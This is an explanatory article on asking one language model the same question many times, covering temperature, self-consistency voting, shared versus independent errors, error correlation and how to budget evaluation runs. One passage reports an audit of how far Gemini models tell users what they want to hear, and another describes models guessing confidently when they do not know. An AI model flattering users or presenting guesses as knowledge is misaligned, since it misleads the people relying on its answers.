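# Asking the same language model many times: why independent samples can improve answers, and when they cannot

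## What it means to run one model several times

Repeated sampling means asking the same language model a question several times and combining the answers. A language model writes text one small piece at a time and chooses each piece partly at random, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers. Developers use repeated sampling to get more accurate answers without further training, and researchers use it to estimate how reliable a model is on a given question.

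Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards (Google's PaLM-540B has 540 billion of them). Whatever the model learned in training is in those weights. A second copy therefore contains no information that the first lacks, and it isn't obvious how running it could add anything.

A model's weights fix a probability distribution over answers, and each run draws one answer from it. Suppose a model answers a word problem with 25 in 60% of its runs, 40 in 30%, and various other numbers in the rest. Someone who runs it once has a 30% chance of seeing 40, and can't tell from that run that 40 was the less likely answer. Fifty runs would give roughly thirty 25s and fifteen 40s, enough to show the approximate shape of the distribution that the weights had already fixed.

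### From weights to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes in its context, meaning all the text in front of it: instructions, the question, any earlier conversation, and the tokens it has already written. From the context and the weights it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

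p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely next token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, works through a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens. A customer-support system has received a refund request, and each token stands for a possible action: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the exponential of the top score is about 12.18 and the four exponentials add up to about 19.13, so the top action gets a probability of 0.637. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities but not the scores. The last column below is one minus the sum of the squares of the four probabilities.

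| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Chance that two runs differ here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

To pick a token, the software gives each token in the vocabulary a slice of the interval from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability, draws a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose slice contains that number. It then appends the token to the context and repeats the calculation. An early difference between two runs therefore changes the input to every later step. The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens.

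Answers vary between runs because the program draws each token at random from the probabilities the model computes. Given the same context and numerical conditions, those probabilities are the same, so a program that reuses the same pseudo-random numbers will reproduce the same answer token for token. Forty runs from one random seed would give the same answer forty times, so each run needs new random numbers to add information.

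Software can also always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. This is called greedy decoding, and it is what a temperature of zero means in practice. On real servers, greedy decoding often gives different text when the same prompt is run again. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. When computers add long lists of numbers, they make small rounding errors that depend on the order of addition, and that order depends on which other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. Rounding also changes the probabilities at higher temperatures, though *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect only between about 0.2 and 0.8.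 This variation is a poor substitute for deliberate sampling because nobody chooses when it happens.

### Instances, samples and chains of thought

An instance, or copy, of a model is one running conversation with it, consisting of the shared weights and its own context. Two instances with different contexts have different probabilities for the next token, even though their weights are identical. If you ask a question in a fresh conversation and ask it again at the end of a long argument, the two answers therefore come from different distributions. Repeated sampling in the strict sense keeps the context the same and changes only the random choices.

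A sample, or run, is one complete answer, including any reasoning that comes before it. The reasoning is usually a chain of thought, a series of written intermediate steps. If a car park holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive, a model can reply "5" at once, or it can first write that there were 3 cars, that 2 more came, and that 3 + 2 = 5. Those steps become part of the context from which the model computes the final number. They also let runs take different routes to a result, because a page of reasoning involves hundreds of random choices instead of the single one in a one-token reply.

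In 2022 researchers drew out such reasoning by placing worked examples in the prompt. Since 2024 developers have trained it into models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good results. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, dates the change to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Users have also lost some control. Under Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers using these models leave the temperature out of their requests and cannot switch reasoning off, though the model determines when and how much it reasons. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which re-ran some grade-school mathematics tests, found that many other reasoning models allowed only a temperature of 1. Someone who samples a current model repeatedly therefore often has to accept the spread of answers produced by the model developer's settings.

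### Voting, averaging and checking

Multiple samples are of little use until someone turns them into one answer. There are three common ways to do this, each suited to different kinds of question.

Voting returns the most common final answer. One test question describes a 60-mile bicycle trip on which Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled runs got 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. If a third run repeated the greedy mistake, the vote would be two to one for 25. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't suit essays, which rarely match word for word even when they are good and on the same subject.

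Averaging suits questions whose answer is a numerical estimate, where runs may give similar numbers but never the same one. Suppose five runs put the height of a tower at 280, 310, 295, 340 and 275 metres, and the true height is 305. No estimate occurs twice, so a vote cannot choose between them. The mean is 300, which is 5 metres off, while the individual estimates are off by 21 metres on average. The mean is closer because the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If all five runs had overestimated the height, the mean would have been too high as well.

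Checking means testing each candidate answer and keeping one that passes. A programmer might ask for ten versions of a function that sorts dates, run each on a few lists whose correct order is known, and discard the versions that fail. This can work even when correct answers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. When it made 250 attempts per problem, at least one succeeded on 56% of the problems. On many of those, most attempts must have failed, but a single success was enough because each project's own tests could identify it. The same tests were used for grading, so the 56% applies to a user who already has tests as good as the grader's.

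### Self-consistency and the 2022 result

The standard form of voting comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. At the time the usual way to get a reasoned answer was to decode greedily, on the view that a problem with one right answer calls for the model's single best attempt. The researchers, at Google, changed that step and left the model alone. Their procedure is short:

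1. Give the model a prompt with a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning (eight for arithmetic), followed by the question.
2. Draw several complete outputs at random, each with its own reasoning.
3. Extract the final answer from each output, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

If the m samples end in answers a_1 to a_m, the method returns the answer a with the largest count Σ_i 1(a_i = a), where 1(a_i = a) is 1 when sample i gave answer a and 0 otherwise. The name "self-consistency" refers to the model's agreement with itself. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, such as 25 miles, while mistakes lead to many different wrong numbers. This assumption fails on questions where most runs make the same mistake, and the vote then returns the wrong answer.

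The best-known result is on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of them with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 independent samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.7 (averaged over ten repetitions of the experiment). The weights and worked examples were the same, so the 17.9-point gain came entirely from the sampling and the vote. LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7%, and a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The smallest model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

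The baseline in this comparison is a greedy answer. A single random sample can be worse than that, because sampling sometimes picks a poor token. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one random sample, and 24.9% with a vote over five samples. Because the model is so weak, the differences are small and the figures are noisy.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each output by the probability the model assigned to it. With probabilities adjusted for length, the weighted count scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain count, because the probabilities of the different outputs were nearly equal. PaLM-540B's probabilities did not separate good solutions from bad ones, and the frequency of the final answers was a much better guide. Without the adjustment, the weighted count scored only 59.9%. A raw probability shrinks with every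 extra token, which favours short outputs whether or not they are correct.

Variety in the reasoning seems to matter a good deal. When the researchers kept greedy decoding and instead varied the prompt, using 40 orderings of the worked examples, LaMDA-137B's score on GSM8K rose only from 17.1% to 19.2%, far below the 27.7% it reached with 40 sampled chains of thought. When the same model reasoned in bare equations, voting raised its score from 5.0% to 6.5%. The researchers attributed this smaller gain to the equations being short, which left less room for the runs to diverge.

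Because the vote counts only final answers, a run with faulty reasoning can still add a correct vote. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B wrongly answered yes when asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sampled run correctly answered no, but supported that answer with slightly inaccurate population figures for Albany, Georgia, and Albany, New York.

Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, because accuracy usually levelled off quickly and each sample requires a full run of the model.

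GSM8K can no longer show gains of this size. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a survey of 158 tests, classes it as a "saturated legacy benchmark" that can reveal little more about leading models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concluded from a re-run in March 2026 that current models handle elementary arithmetic robustly. A model that solves 95% of a test can gain at most five percentage points from voting. The 2022 figures are good evidence that sampling the same model several times can produce better answers than a single run, but they don't show how much voting helps a current model on questions it still has difficulty with.

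### Independent runs, communicating runs and different models

Independent sampling means that each run makes its own random choices and receives no information from the others. The 40 chains of thought in each PaLM-540B vote were independent, and so were the 250 attempts in Brown and colleagues' software experiment, although each of those attempts was a long exchange between the model and a set of code-editing tools. Independent runs can still make related mistakes, because they all start from the same weights and the same question.

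Many current systems instead let the runs communicate. Anthropic observed that Claude Fable 5.2, on coding tasks at its higher effort settings, sometimes starts subagents (further instances that it directs) to review its work. The reviewer has the first instance's work in its context, and that work shifts the probabilities of everything the reviewer writes. Its agreement therefore can't count as a second vote the way a fresh run's would. The review may still be useful, because finding a mistake in a solution is a different task from producing one, but its value has to be measured separately.

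It also matters whether the answers come from one model or from several different models. A classical ensemble in machine learning pools the outputs of several trained models, each with its own weights. Wang and colleagues called their method a "self-ensemble" to mark the contrast, since they took a vote among 40 answers from PaLM-540B, all generated with the same weights. If the model learned a false fact in training, that fact can affect all 40 answers. A different model may not have learned it, but a mixed group can also include worse models. Users of commercial services may not know whether they are sampling one model or several because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the model version or the routing of requests may change between two calls that look identical to the user.

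## Why two runs of the same model make different mistakes

When random sampling gives two runs different tokens, each run generates the rest of its response from a different context. Often only the wording differs and both runs reach the same answer, but sometimes a single different token leads to a different answer.

### How one token changes the rest of an answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched the output of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for tokens that strongly affected the final answer. They generated one greedy answer to each question. At each position in that answer, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. They identified the influential tokens by abrupt changes in the mix of final answers.

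One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that point the greedy answer named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara. The greedy answer also went on to place Sara in a film in which she did not appear. The deciding token need not look important. In a word problem about electricity use, the likeliest final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by". (Both were wrong.)

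Bigelow and colleagues detected abrupt changes in 43% of questions from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 27% of GSM8K problems, and none of a set of coin-flip puzzles. These figures are rough because they come from about 30 questions per test. On most of the remaining questions, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer no matter how the researchers resampled.

An early mistake tends to persist because it becomes part of the context for everything after it. In an example from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9677 is not a prime number and then supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. GPT-4 and ChatGPT opened more than 95% of their answers to such questions with "yes" or "no", so any reasoning came too late to affect that choice. Yet the models could often recognise their false explanations as wrong when shown them in a separate conversation.

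Reasoning before answering removes that trap, but mistakes in the reasoning can also be hard to undo. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two small reasoning models a correct solution to a competition problem as the start of their own reasoning and let them continue. The researchers then repeated the test after changing only the result inside the solution, by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for the other, so the models corrected the planted error in only about a third of runs.

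Errors also seem to come early. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model made more than 85% of its derailing errors in the first 30% of its text. This is partly because failed runs continued long after the error, which made it appear early relative to the total length.

### Mistakes that copies share and mistakes they don't

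Whether a second run repeats a mistake depends on what caused the mistake. A slip is a local error in a step the model usually gets right, such as writing 7 × 8 = 54. A fresh run will probably get that step right, although it may slip somewhere else. Some slips are more systematic. On a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that equals 8.9 m/s² but gave the result as 9.8. For the first digit of the result, the model assigned a probability of 54% to 9 and 29% to 8. Gravity at the Earth's surface is 9.8 m/s², so the model may have been reproducing a familiar number. Most other runs that reached the same point would make the same slip.

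The model can also choose an unsuitable method in some runs. For example, it might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 contain the digit 7. One method is to count the numbers without a 7 and subtract that count from 1,000, which gives the correct answer, 271. Another is to add the 100 numbers with a 7 in the units place, the 100 with a 7 in the tens place and the 100 with a 7 in the hundreds place. This gives 300, which is too high because numbers such as 77 are counted twice. If the model uses the first method in 60% of its runs, the most common answer across many runs will usually be 271. If it uses the second method that often, more runs will only make 300 look more certain.

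Zhu and colleagues tested how often a failed run could have gone differently by sampling new continuations from the last valid step before an error. In more than 20% of failed runs, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the model could have solved the problem from that point. The test may understate the role of luck, since a run can settle on a poor method well before its first invalid step, and a fresh run could choose a different one.

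Runs often share misreadings because they all receive the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 each time. The runs disagreed with one another, but no vote among them could have produced the correct answer.

When a question is ambiguous, runs may fill in the missing information differently. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of "Who is the current British head of state?", where the answer depends on whether the model assumes the year is 2021 or 2024. Resampling would show how often the model makes each assumption, but it can't establish the date, which the user has to supply.

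Answers vary most between runs when the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If the model never learned a fact, more samples can't recover it, and choosing the most common answer only selects the most frequent guess. The disagreement is a useful warning that the model doesn't know. That warning is weaker when there are few possible answers, since two guesses at a yes-or-no question will agree at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score.

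Runs tend to repeat the same mistake when the model has learned a misconception. If its training text mostly said that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, every run would be likely to say so, and the agreement between runs would make the false answer look better supported. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it in its greedy answer and in all 15 further samples. They tested Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Resampling can therefore correct a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

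Tan and colleagues suggest that the causes may be misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they did not test this. Their definition also includes some errors that are very likely but not certain. A wrong answer with a probability of 95% would appear in all 15 samples 46% of the time.

### Slips over 200 steps

Suppose a calculation takes 200 steps, and at each step the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake it never corrects. The chance that a run contains no such mistake is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Roughly seven runs in eight are wrong, but the right answer may easily be the most common one.

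Slips at different steps usually lead to different final numbers. About 27% of runs contain exactly one slip, but it can fall at any of 200 steps. The chance that a run slips at step 57 and nowhere else is only about 0.14%. Even if a slip at step 57 always led to the same wrong number, the right answer would be 99 times as common as that number. Runs with two or more slips produce even more varied answers. A set of forty runs would contain about five correct answers on average, while two wrong answers would only occasionally match. Five runs would not be enough, because the right answer would appear at least twice in only 14% of sets that size.

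This argument fails if even one step has a systematic slip. If the 200 steps include one like the 9.8 in the physics question, where the wrong digit is nearly twice as likely as the right one, the wrong final answer will be nearly twice as common as the right one. The argument is also weaker for multiple-choice questions, because hundreds of possible slips can lead to only a few options.

Now suppose the model slips just as often but has also learned a wrong conversion factor, which it uses in every run. The 13% of runs without a slip all give the same wrong number, and the others scatter as before. The counts show the same pattern as with the correct factor, one answer far ahead of many rare ones, so no one could tell from them that the most common answer is wrong.

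Voting after each step, instead of once at the end, stops slips from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Even with one slip per 100,000 moves, fewer than one run in 30,000 would finish without an error. The system sampled at least three answers for every move, drew more if those did not settle the vote, and completed the puzzle with no errors. The number of unsettled moves fell exponentially from round to round, as expected if the errors are mostly random. A few moves took notably more rounds than the rest, and voting would not have corrected a move on which most samples made the same mistake.

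### Variation from prompts, tools and rounding

Besides drawing new random numbers, a user can make runs differ by rewording the question, which changes the context from the start. If one wording leads the model to misread the question in every run, runs that use another wording may avoid the mistake.

The order of material in the prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues got only a small gain from reordering the worked examples, but the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can have a large effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes a test by Ding in which the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when the options were in a different order. Some of the agreement between runs evidently came from a bias toward a position in the list, which runs share when they are all given the options in the same order.

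Tools add variation from outside the model. Two runs that search the web may receive different pages, and a program may finish in one run and time out in the other. Tools can also cause runs to make the same error, for instance if they all find the same inaccurate page.

Rounding makes even greedy decoding vary on a busy server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. Most of the 80 versions must have diverged later.

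Thinking Machines Lab confirmed that the main cause was changing batches, not the common explanation that a processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order. With software that adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The open-source server program SGLang has since adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

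### How training narrows the range of answers

Many current reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks the results, and training raises the probability of the text that led to correct answers. Methods that already succeed often get rewarded more, so they can crowd out rarer methods that are just as valid.

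In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lose different ideas in this way or only different wordings. They compared two models trained on a stronger model's written solutions with versions of the same models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. They sampled 128 continuations per model from each of 200 partial solutions to competition problems, and used another language model to group the continuations that meant the same thing. After reinforcement learning, the share of continuations in the largest group rose by 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7.0 for Gemma-3-12B, and the number of distinct groups fell by about 2 and 8, respectively. The models had lost some different mathematical ideas, though the change for Qwen3-8B was modest.

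Mazes gave a clearer result because two solutions can't differ only in wording. On 500 mazes, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 7.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 13.0% after it. The researchers then blocked every move that would have hit a wall. With those moves blocked, the model succeeded in 62.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning and only 39.2% after it. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid walls but had also made it less likely to try other valid routes.

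The same training made errors easier to repair. At dead ends in the mazes, Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. Saha and colleagues conjecture that single runs improve because they contain fewer invalid steps and recover from more of them, while the runs as a group become less varied, which gives a vote fewer different methods to draw on. The 200 partial solutions all came from correct work, so the experiment doesn't show whether wrong answers also become more alike. Althoubi found that wrong answers coincide more often with a model's reasoning mode on than with it off.

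Runs of the same model can give very similar responses even when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 1. They measured the similarity of each pair of responses with software that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. With a temperature of 2 and a sampling rule meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs were still above 0.8. The study did not compare models before and after their later training, so it can't show how much that training contributed to the similarity.

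Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the similarity of about 0.8 but objected to the comparison, because two responses to the same request share a topic and a format. They will therefore score well above a random pair even if their ideas differ, as when one describes time as a river and the other as a thief. When the researchers compared only responses with different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody has yet measured how similar a matched set of human answers would be.

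The concentration is easier to see in the ideas themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Others compared it to pickpockets, glaciers or candles, so the models could produce other ideas but rarely did. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the researchers could classify. A prompt that cast the model as a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery" lowered this share to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

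## In what sense the samples are independent

All ten runs of DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but they were probably still independent in the sense used in probability theory. Two events are independent if learning how one turned out doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose a model has a success rate of 30% on some question and its first run gets the answer wrong. Nothing from the first run reaches the second, so the second run's chance of success is still 30%. If the success rate is close to zero, as it may have been for the DEEPSEEK question, ten runs will probably all fail without any of them influencing another.

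Suppose someone picks a question at random from a test, without knowing how hard it is, and sees the first run fail. The failure is evidence that the question is hard, so a second failure becomes more likely. Over the whole test, the errors of two runs are correlated even though neither run affects the other. Whether the runs are independent therefore depends on whether the question is fixed or drawn at random.

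Repeated runs on a fixed question are guaranteed to be independent only in their random numbers. If a search engine goes down for an hour, all the runs that needed it in that hour may fail together. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested for such shared influences in plain text generation. They used a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempted each of 500 competition problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something in a session affected all the attempts at a problem, the problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance allows. The correlation from such session effects was 0.0007, where 0 means independence and 1 means that a session's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail together.

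### Eckhardt and Lee's model

The arithmetic for random questions comes from a study of software for uses such as flight control. Engineers had long made hardware more reliable by installing several copies of a component, and in the 1970s and 1980s some proposed a similar approach for software. Separate teams would write versions of a program to the same specification, and the system would follow the majority of their outputs. For hardware, engineers calculated reliability by multiplying the failure probabilities of the copies. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows when the same calculation is valid for versions of a program.

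They imagined the population of all programs that programmers might write to the specification, with each version drawn from it at random. For any input x, let f(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on x. Two versions drawn independently both fail on x with probability f(x) × f(x). In use, however, the inputs vary too, so the probability that both versions fail on a random input is the average of this product:

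P(both fail) = mean of f² = (mean of f)² + variance of f

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. If the failures were independent, the probability that both versions fail would be (mean of f)², without the variance term. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if f has the same value on practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, however carefully the teams were kept apart.

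Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though the coins don't influence each other.

The discrepancy can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average failure probability is about 2 in 10,000. From their figures, the correlation between the failures of two versions is only 0.03, but both versions fail together about 150 times as often as independence predicts. An engineer who assumed independence would order five versions to get the failure probability of the whole system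 below one in a billion, but Eckhardt and Lee calculated that it would take seventeen.

Eckhardt and Lee's model applies almost unchanged to language models, with the question as the input and drawing a sample in place of commissioning a program. It arguably fits language models better, because their answers are random draws from a fixed distribution, whereas Eckhardt and Lee conceded that real studies of redundant software would seldom draw a strict random sample of programs.

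Bruno de Finetti proved that this picture applies to any series of right and wrong results whose order carries no information and which could in principle go on for ever. Such a series behaves as if someone drew a success rate at random, kept it hidden, and then repeatedly tossed a coin with that success rate. The tosses are independent once the rate is known, and all the correlation comes from not knowing it. The correlation in such a series can therefore be zero or positive but never negative.

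### A test with easy and hard questions

Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on half the questions in a test and 0.3 on the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.6. The table gives the probabilities for two runs on the same question.

| Result of two runs | Easy question | Hard question | Random question | Random question, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
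| One right, one wrong | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Both wrong | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The runs are independent once the question is fixed, so the first two columns come from multiplying success and failure rates. The third column is the average of the first two. The failure probability is 0.1 on one half of the test and 0.7 on the other, which averages 0.4. Both runs fail on 25% of random questions, whereas two independent errors with a probability of 0.4 would occur together on 16%. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the failure probability across questions.

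After one wrong answer, the probability that the question is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and the probability that the next run fails rises from 0.4 to 0.625. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the general rule that, after one failure, the probability of another is the mean of f plus the variance of f divided by the mean. Here that is 0.4 + 0.09/0.4 = 0.625. Someone who already knew the question was hard would put the probability of failure at 0.7 both before and after the first run.

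The error correlation, r, expresses the excess of joint failures on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the variance of f divided by the largest value that the variance could have at the same average accuracy:

r = variance of f / (mean of f × (1 − mean of f)) = 0.09 / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.375

The correlation is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always solves some questions and never solves the others. Greedy decoding with no rounding differences gives a correlation of 1, because every run on a question produces the same answer. The formula is symmetric in right and wrong answers, so successes have the same correlation as errors.

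### The effective number of samples

Correlated runs give less information about a model's average accuracy than the same number of uncorrelated ones. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average accuracy in the example, 0.6, but asks only one randomly chosen question, n times. Each run scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write s for the average accuracy. The variance of a single score is s(1 − s), which is 0.24 here, and the covariance between the scores of any two runs is r times that. The sum of n scores has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the average of the scores has a variance of

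s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the runs were uncorrelated, the variance would be s(1 − s)/n. The correlated runs are therefore as precise as a smaller number of uncorrelated ones, the effective number of samples:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.375, five runs are equivalent to 2 uncorrelated ones, forty to 2.56 and a thousand to 2.66. The effective number always stays below 1/r, or about 2.67, because all the runs are on the same question. In the example, a thousand runs would show almost exactly whether that question's success rate is 0.9 or 0.3, but both rates are 0.3 away from the average that the person wanted to know, and only runs on other questions can correct that error. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people from the same household, who tend to resemble one another.

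Measured correlations are often higher than 0.375. Bay and Yearick calculated them from the logs of Brown and colleagues' experiments, in which two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.41 on GSM8K, and 0.48 and 0.61 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. For estimating average accuracy, 10,000 attempts at one problem were about as informative as two uncorrelated samples.

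Sida Wang of Meta (not the Wang of the self-consistency experiments) reached a similar figure by a different method in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). After grouping models of similar accuracy, Wang found that their success rates on different questions closely followed a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average accuracy. In that distribution, half of the total variance comes from differences between questions and half from differences between runs. The error correlation is therefore 0.5 at any accuracy, and the ceiling is two samples.

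Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web search, show correlations in the same range or higher. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. The correlation was 0.77 on the easiest of the three levels, 0.75 on the middle one and 0.63 on the hardest. GPT-4o's correlation ranged from 0.66 on the middle level to 0.30 on the hardest, where it answered 6.6% of questions correctly. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents, eight model set-ups had correlations between 0.50 and 0.74.

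Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as desirable because it means an agent tends to succeed or fail on the same questions each time. That is reasonable for someone who needs predictable behaviour, but it also means that repeated runs add little to an estimate of accuracy. The correlation also depends on the test as much as on the agent. A test whose questions were all equally hard would give a correlation of zero for any agent, however consistent it seemed on other tests.

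Repeated judgements can be even more redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* studies models that rate the same item, such as a proposed answer, ten times.

That paper (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between ratings, among items with the same true status, across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one dataset. The ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

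Ignoring the correlation makes results look more certain than they are. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how far Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, analysed 8,830 responses as if they were independent. They came from only 350 prompts, each put to eight model variants under three sets of instructions. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was low, at 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the full set gave about as much information as 1,716 independent responses. As the paper notes, its published confidence intervals were therefore roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects kept the same direction in an analysis that accounted for the shared prompts.

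### More questions or more runs

The practical lesson for anyone measuring average accuracy is to spend a limited budget on more questions before spending it on more runs. If m random questions get n runs each, the variance of the estimated accuracy is

(variance between questions) / m + (average variance between runs on one question) / (m × n)

In the example with easy and hard questions, the total variance of 0.24 splits into 0.09 between questions and 0.15 between runs of the same question. With a budget of 400 runs, the variance between runs contributes 0.15/400 to the squared standard error however the runs are divided, so only the number of questions matters. The standard error is 9.7 percentage points with 10 questions run 40 times each, 3.6 points with 100 questions run 4 times each, and 2.4 points with 400 questions run once each.

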